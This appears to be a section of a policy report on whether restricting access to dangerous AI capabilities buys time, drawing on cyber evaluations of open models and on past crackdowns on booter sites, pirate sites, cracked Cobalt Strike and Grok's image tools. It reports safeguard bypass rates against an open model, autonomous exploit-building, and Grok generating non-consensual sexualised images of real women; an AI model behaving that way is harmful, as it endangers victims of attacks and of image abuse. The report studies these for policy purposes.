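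These figures could be too low. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Raschka also points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

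The lag also depends on the task. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good overall as a closed model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. A month later, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the best models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed every step in one of its ten attempts at the network attack, and a misuser who can run a model many times may care more about its best attempt than its average.

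By the end of the summer of 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted most tightly in April. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in September, reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete and sophisticated attacks on its own. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never got past those of Claude models.

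Anthropic sells a closed rival to GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in such a finding. The two models may also have the same kind of ability but not be equally good at it. Barry's estimate suggests counting back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August, which gives a date in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even so, the restriction on Mythos Preview seems to have kept that kind of ability from the public for about five months, and probably not much longer.

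### Imitation, theft and falling costs

A capability can spread even if no leading developer publishes a model that has it. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the old one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI names distillation as one way that Chinese and open-weight developers might keep up with the leaders. A host can look for customers who send a suspiciously large number of varied requests, and identity checks make it harder to spread those requests over hundreds of accounts. But the good answers that make a model useful to customers are also what an imitator needs to train its own.

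Stealing a model is quicker than training a similar one, and it gives the thief the model itself. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect competitors, governments and major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of the most capable models. A thief who publishes the weights spreads the capability further than one who keeps them secret, but neither has to follow the developer's access rules.

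The third route is to build the same ability without any contact with the original model, and this gets cheaper every year. Training a program to recognise the pictures in a standard test set with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to better chips and better methods. The computing that AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computing needed for image recognition halved about every nine months. Together these trends would halve the cost roughly every six and a half months, which fits the fall from $1,000 to $5.

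The evidence for language models is thinner. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a similar rate of decline. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If that rate held, a model of the same ability would cost about $170,000 to train in 2028.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, meaning that more people can afford to build a model with a given level of ability. The same progress also has a performance effect, because a company that spends as much as before gets a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each dangerous capability first and stay ahead, while smaller developers reach it later. Rules that apply to only a handful of companies can cover a new capability when it first appears, but not once smaller developers have it too.

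Some dangerous tools may never meet the condition that only a few big companies can make them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

Running a model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

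### Restriction as a way of buying time

If a capability will spread anyway, the best reason to restrict it is to give people time to prepare. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Toner, calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when researchers can see what misusers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability becomes widely available.

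Toner argued against proposals to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous models by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building stronger safeguards. She distinguished policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Training frontier models takes enormous computing clusters, so a government can find and regulate their makers. A fixed level of capability costs less to reach each year, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people. Preventing misuse requires the second kind of policy, because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack.

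She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. That hasn't happened in the real world, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that control of nuclear weapons has been enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Opioid pills are in between, because their makers are easy to license but illegal producers can make substitutes.

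Toner objects to permanent restriction but supports limited delay. Keeping the best models private for months or years and forecasting which capabilities are coming both lengthen the buffer. Defenders can use that time to train power grid and water system operators, build security tools with the best models, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that as the cost of building advanced AI falls, it becomes less feasible to manage risk only by changing what models can do or who gets them. The paper defines adaptation as changing other parts of society to reduce the harm from a given set of capabilities and a given pattern of spread. Naloxone is a similar measure for opioids because it reverses overdoses without restricting supply.

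A delay is useful only if defenders act during it; otherwise it just postpones attacks. Suppose hospitals need a year to replace vulnerable software, and open models catch up after five months. The hospitals are then exposed for seven months. A further three months' delay would cut this to four, so a delay can help even if it's too short to protect them completely.

Five months did not give everyone enough time to prepare for models like Mythos Preview. Glasswing's partners used the head start to find flaws, but attackers can exploit a flaw before its fix reaches people's computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on Firefox from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. The remedy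 is for software makers to deliver fixes faster, and an access rule for closed models can't speed up that delivery.

Open-weight developers can give defenders a little time to prepare by delaying the release of a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks is enough time to patch a few urgent flaws but far too little for a hospital to replace its systems.

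Toner admits that her approach could fail. The buffer may be too short to use if AI improves fast enough to create several new threats at once, or if someone suddenly finds a way to make public models much better at hacking. She still thinks defenders should concentrate on using the time they get. People who think adaptation is nearly impossible in some field, such as defence against engineered viruses, have more reason to favour a long and even invasive restriction there. Pilz and colleagues make a similar exception for capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and say governments should prepare early to restrict them.

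### The case for open weights

The properties that make open weights hard to control also make them useful. UK AISI points out that people can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own task and rely on it not to change. Some safety research is possible only with the weights. Reliability mattered in the June shutdown, when customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost their tools overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Nobody could have taken away a model they had already downloaded.

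Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds examples of people whom the commercial market tends to neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose cassava disease by pointing a phone at a leaf, even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Mozilla promotes open software, but these are clearly good uses, and neither requires a model that can attack a network. They are a strong reason not to ban open weights in general, but a much weaker reason to publish the most dangerous models.

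Z.ai's argument applies to the dangerous models themselves. Baptista and Chen report that the company said advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed companies. There is some support for this, as The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

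Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that fast. This objection seems right for organisations that are slow to update, including many that people depend on most. It is weaker for a company like Hugging Face, whose skilled engineers can put a new model to work immediately. Publishing such a model probably helps the best defenders and hurts the worst ones.

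Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have left the strongest open models, which are Chinese, available for download elsewhere.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Some researchers hope to keep the benefits of open weights by publishing models that lack the most dangerous knowledge. The simplest method is to exclude certain material from the training data, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible. This should be harder to undo than refusal training, because a person would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, rather than only change how the model responds.

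Filtering has several limits. A user can still give a filtered model a scientific paper and ask questions about it. Filtering also works much better for specialised facts than for general skills. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a model that lacked the skills for hacking would also be a poor programmer. Filtering also depends on the developer being willing to do it. UK AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

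In biology, it may be possible to restrict the data used to train models. The biosecurity specialist Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, accepts that removing published information about infectious diseases from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. But most of the data that future biological models will need has not yet been produced. Yassif proposes that laboratories share the riskiest new datasets only with responsible users, and protect data more strictly the more dangerous it is. This resembles controlling the chemicals from which traffickers make fentanyl. It could stop someone from training a dangerous model, which no rule about access to finished models can do. But data is also easy to copy, so the leak calculation applies to every laboratory that holds it.

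### Misusers who are not dependent, and harm from a few people

Dependence was the main reason that restricting OxyContin drove some people to heroin. A person who loses access to an AI model doesn't go through withdrawal, so someone who was only curious may give up, much as a teenager who can't get pills can. Determined criminals still want money or revenge, and they can try another model in minutes without meeting a dangerous dealer. Substitution may therefore be weaker among AI misusers than among dependent drug users, though it will probably be strong among professional criminals.

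The substitutes also differ in risk. Heroin was more dangerous than the pills it replaced, but a misuser who loses access to the best hosted model usually has to settle for a weaker one. By the break-even rule for switching, harm then falls even if everyone switches. That advantage disappears as open models catch up. Harm could even rise if misusers switch from a hosted model, where the provider would have caught them, to an unmonitored open model that is almost as good.

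A less favourable difference is how many people have to succeed before serious harm occurs. Each person who misuses opioids mostly risks their own life, so halving the number of misusers roughly halves the deaths. With AI, a single misuser who succeeds might cause a catastrophe. The next table gives the chance that at least one misuser succeeds, again assuming that they act independently.

| Chance that each misuser succeeds | 1,000 misusers | 500 misusers |
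|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 4.9% |

If each misuser has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, a policy that stops half of them barely changes the chance of a disaster. If each has a 0.01 percent chance, the same policy nearly halves it. The average number of successes halves in both cases, from 10 to 5 and from 0.1 to 0.05. That average is the right measure for fraud, where each crime adds to the damage, and the comparison with opioids works fairly well there. For an engineered epidemic, the chance of even one success matters more.

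Misusers also differ in skill, and a restriction may stop mainly the less skilled ones. Suppose 990 casual misusers each have a 0.001 percent chance of success and ten experts each have a 1 percent chance. Stopping all the casual misusers reduces the number of misusers by 99 percent, but it lowers the chance that at least one succeeds only from 10.5 to 9.6 percent. A large fall in the number of people misusing a model, like the fall in teenage opioid misuse, could therefore leave most of the danger in place.

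But the model itself may turn casual misusers into competent ones. If a strong model raised each of those 990 people's chance of success to 0.1 percent, the overall chance would be about 66 percent, and keeping the model from them would bring it back to about 10 percent. So a restriction does the most good when the capability would help unskilled people a lot and experts only a little.

### Steps that still need physical goods

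Some harmful plans eventually require a physical product, which can't be downloaded. A person who designs a virus with an AI model still has to make it, and most laboratories order their DNA from companies that synthesise it. As with prescription opioids, each order has to be manufactured, there are relatively few manufacturers, the product is sent by post, and a supplier who becomes suspicious can refuse the next order. The supplier can check both the customer and the sequence, as a pharmacist checks both the patient and the prescription.

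Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the buyer used a hosted model, an open one or none. Toner lists it among the measures governments could strengthen during an adaptation buffer. But a buyer turned away by one company may find a less careful one, and laboratories can buy machines to make their own DNA. New sequences designed by AI are also hard to screen. Yassif says that the Nuclear Threat Initiative has developed a method for screening them, and a standard format for telling DNA suppliers what such a sequence is meant to do.

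Restricting the supply of computer chips works better for limiting who can build AI models than for limiting who can use them. Training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit how many groups assemble that many. But the controls can't stop someone from running a published model on eight chips in a basement.

Hacking involves almost no physical steps that could be controlled, because both the tool and the target are digital. Criminals who want money have to move it, often through a bank that checks its customers, but someone who only wants to shut down a hospital's computers doesn't have to move any money.

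## What happened when digital tools and content were restricted

Restrictions on digital goods have usually reduced misuse for weeks or months, and have deterred casual users more than committed ones. Police, courts and companies have tried them on websites that sell cyberattacks, pirated films, a widely stolen hacking tool and an AI image generator. Because people could copy these goods or quickly find a replacement, these cases are a better guide to restricting AI than prescription opioids are. The evidence is strongest for the attack websites and weakest for the image generator.

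### Attack-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. People with no technical skill can order one from a "booter", a website that typically charges $10 to $20 for a month of attacks. Many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Police can seize a booter's web address, but its owner can buy another within hours.

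Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how attacks changed after police action between June 2016 and April 2019. They recorded many of the attacks with decoy servers set up to look like the badly configured machines that booters exploit, and also collected the running totals that booters advertise. They estimated the number of attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for periods when the actual number was well below that. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar methods and two further sets of attack records to study larger operations in 2022 and 2023.

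| Action | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hackers' forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize one large booter, Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 49 addresses (December 2022) | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
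| US authorities seize 13 more addresses (May 2023) | No clear fall | – |

Closing a single booter, Webstresser, had the shortest measurable effect. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled afterwards, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Closing the booter market on HackForums took no booters offline, but it made working ones harder to find.

The estimate for December 2018 is less reliable than it looks. Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. In their figures, attacks were already about 40 percent below the expected level for eight weeks from late October, when a US court sentenced a creator of the attack program Mirai. Those eight weeks ended almost exactly when the FBI acted, so part of the December drop may have been a continuation of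 the earlier one. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found that attacks fell after the December seizures, but only temporarily.

The 2022 operation, the largest up to then, took down 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters that police took down in May 2023 returned, typically in less than two days. Even the six-week effect of the first wave is probably an upper limit, since attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

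The booters that returned drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits at their new addresses than at their old ones. The number of attacks still recovered, which Vu and colleagues attribute mainly to new, smaller booters. When police acted again in May, visits to the sites that had returned after the first wave fell by 70 percent but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining customers were fewer and more committed.

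### Warnings to people searching for an attack

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. They were a purely demand-side measure, because they did not shut down any booters.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, which had both been rising. In 2017, attacks on British targets grew about 60 percent as fast as attacks on American ones. While the adverts ran, attacks on British targets stopped increasing, and growth in attacks on American targets sped up slightly. They estimate that the British number stayed flat for seven or eight months before rising again. They think the adverts deterred new customers, many of whom had believed that buying an attack was legal or would not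 be prosecuted.

The adverts' effect outlasted that of every seizure, but it was smaller. The adverts only stopped attacks from increasing, whereas the seizures cut them by up to about a third for a few weeks.

Other causes are also possible. A British court sentenced a teenager over a booter called vDOS the same month the adverts began. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) point out in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that the NCA was also visiting suspected users at home during the campaign. The adverts drew only 517 clicks in January 2018, although a warning can deter someone who reads it without clicking.

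Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They used difference-in-differences to compare each country with similar countries that ran no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Relative to the comparison countries, attacks rose by about 30 percent during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese campaign. Each comparison involved only four or five countries, so an unusual month in one of them could produce results like these.

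The test may also have missed a real effect, because it counted attacks by the victim's country. In one booter's records, fewer than half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, and Dutch adverts could not have reached the other attackers. But the British study has the same weakness and still found an effect. The British adverts were cheap enough to be worth trying again, though seven attempts without a clear success make it doubtful that adverts alone produced the British result.

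### Blocking pirate sites

In 2012, British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, probably the best-known source of pirated films and music. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another group in November 2014. The blocks left copies of the films online and only made them harder to reach.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) found that blocking a single pirate site did not increase the use of legal ones. People instead went to other pirate sites or used virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round a block by routing traffic through another computer. The 2013 blocks significantly reduced piracy and increased visits to legal subscription services by 12 percent on average, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Website Blocking Revisited*. The trade publication Advanced Television (2020) reported increases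 of 7 to 12 percent across the rounds that blocked many sites.

The design is fairly good for a study without random assignment. The researchers had monthly records of more than 50,000 British internet users for the 2014 blocks, according to *Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a catalogue of copyright research. They used difference-in-differences to compare people who had regularly visited the sites before they were blocked with people who had rarely visited them.

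Danaher and colleagues explain the different effects of blocking one site and blocking many by the effort of searching. A person who loses one site can switch to another they already know, but someone who loses all the familiar ones has to find a new site, decide whether to trust it and perhaps learn to use a VPN. At some point, a subscription is less trouble.

Visits to legal services rose by a modest 12 percent. Existing subscribers who watched a little more would also raise that figure, so it doesn't show what share of pirates began to pay. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed in an earlier version of the paper that the research centre behind the work receives money from the Motion Picture Association of America, though they said that nobody outside had any control over the work.

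TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* summarises work by other researchers, who agree that blocking led some households away from piracy but found no significant change in legal viewing. Searches rose after the blocks and returned to normal within a few months, by which time the most persistent users had probably learned to get round the blocks. A 2024 study by Danaher, Smith, Telang and a fourth researcher again found more legal consumption, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The evidence that broad blocking reduces piracy is fairly strong, but it is less clear how many pirates become customers.

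### Unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Security teams use the program Cobalt Strike to imitate an attack on their own networks. Its maker, Fortra, sells it to vetted customers, but criminals have long used "cracked" copies, which run without a licence. Of the four cases, this one most resembles a leaked AI model, because a cracked copy keeps working whatever Fortra does.

A criminal who breaks into a network with Cobalt Strike controls the infected computers from a server, which a hosting company can switch off. In March 2023 a US court gave Fortra, Microsoft and a security group for the health sector permission to act against these servers, and Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced the action the next month. In July 2024, British police led an operation that reported 690 server addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down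 593 of them.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80 percent in two years. That would be a larger and longer-lasting effect than any booter seizure achieved. But Fortra sells the product, and it does not explain how it counted the copies or how many there were at the start. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* repeats the number without an independent check.

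Outside evidence suggests a smaller change. Recorded Future, a company that tracks criminal servers, still ranks Cobalt Strike as the most prominent tool of its kind in its *2025 Year in Review*. Cobalt Strike's share of the servers it detected fell, but the company was also detecting more kinds of server, which would lower the share even if nobody had stopped using Cobalt Strike. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp but brief rise in Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025.

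Criminals may also have moved to other tools. Spamhaus, which monitors the servers that control infected computers, found that activity rose by 26 percent in the first half of 2025, the first rise in more than 18 months. It called Cobalt Strike "ever-present" and reported that use of two rivals, Sliver and Havoc, had risen sharply. Both are free and open to anyone, so no seller can vet their users. Their growth may have had other causes, but it is what one would expect if criminals had switched tools because of the crackdown. So an 80 percent fall in copies of one program is poor evidence that attacks fell by a similar amount.

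### Grok's image tools

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In December 2025 it became able to edit pictures. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65 percent using a broader definition that included men and children.

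xAI then restricted the tool in two steps. On 8 January it limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, although the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). This was an access restriction, but a crude one, since it checked whether people would pay and not what they wanted the tool for. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer undress real people in pictures, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. That second step was a refusal, and it covered subscribers too.

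Nobody has published a good measurement of either step's separate effect. Conger and colleagues say the first step significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure, and the second step came only six days later. After the second step, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The best later figures are from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They sampled two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined about 50,000 in which it made an image. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and people checked the results. About 3 percent of the conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Nearly a quarter of the people depicted were private individuals, and the abuse continued throughout the five weeks.

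The fall from at least 41 percent to 3 percent is very large, but the two figures measure different things. Conger and colleagues counted any sexualised picture of a woman, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only those that a user had asked for and that showed a real person. Fontana and colleagues could also have missed some abuse, because the images in 1,436 conversations were no longer available. Even if all of those had been abusive, the share would have been below 6 percent. Different definitions probably can't account for the whole gap, so the share of abusive images on X almost certainly fell.

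The cause of the decline is harder to establish. The craze took off after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and it might have faded without any restriction. Governments had also opened investigations, which may have frightened some users.

Some of the abuse may have moved to places where researchers can't count it. Neither restriction initially covered Grok's own app or website, where people can make images in private. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind such images, notes that journalists found free users could still reach Grok's image tools there after X put them behind a paywall. TechSpot, citing The Verge, reported that people in Britain could still use Grok to undress images of real women after the second restriction, even with a free account. Fontana and colleagues looked only at public posts, so their 3 percent would not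 include images made in private.

No one has measured how many Grok users moved to other companies' tools either. The closest evidence comes from an earlier event, the passage of a US bill against fake pornographic images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compares forums for such images with similar communities before and after the bill passed. On one site, people added about 103 more posts a week tagged "AI-generated" than expected from the comparison communities. The bill evidently did not suppress demand there, and Grok users who still wanted such images could have found them elsewhere.

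### Why some effects lasted longer than others

Effects tended to last while someone kept applying the measure. Police seized a group of booters on one day and then left the market alone for months, and the British adverts lost their effect within a few months of ending. By contrast, Fortra constantly looks for new servers, and X, like any company that hosts an AI model, can apply its filter to every request. But keeping a restriction in place was not always enough. HackForums never reopened its booter market, yet attacks recovered after 13 weeks, and sellers moved to the chat services Discord and Telegram.

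Closing many sites helped when they made up most of the market, but the number closed is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a customer to find another. In 2018 the FBI closed two of the three biggest booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In 2022 and 2023 police seized four times as many web addresses, but the two biggest booters, with more than half of all the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. That may be why the effect of the larger operation lasted no longer than that of the 2018 one.

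Small obstacles stopped many casual users. When PayPal closed the booter vDOS's accounts, only 11 percent of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study cited by Collier and colleagues. Three quarters of the internet addresses that visited a booter seized in 2022 or 2023 visited only one. Fewer than 3 percent of visits came through a service that hides the visitor's location, so most visitors were probably not skilled or careful criminals.

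Losing casual users did not always reduce harm for long. Booters that came back online still had few visits, but the number of attacks recovered, perhaps because a few heavy users order many attacks each. With Grok, casual users seem to have done most of the damage. Specialised tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, but one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. Videos take more work than pictures, but the gap is so wide that most of Grok's users had probably never looked for a specialised tool. An obstacle should prevent more harm among these users than among a booter's regular customers.

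Only the piracy studies test whether a legal alternative helps, and their results conflict. The police adverts also pointed people towards legal work in computer security, but nobody has measured the effect of that separately. A legal alternative could help with some misuse of AI. A teenager curious about hacking can practise on systems built for the purpose, and a professional can apply to a trusted-access programme, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal version to switch to.
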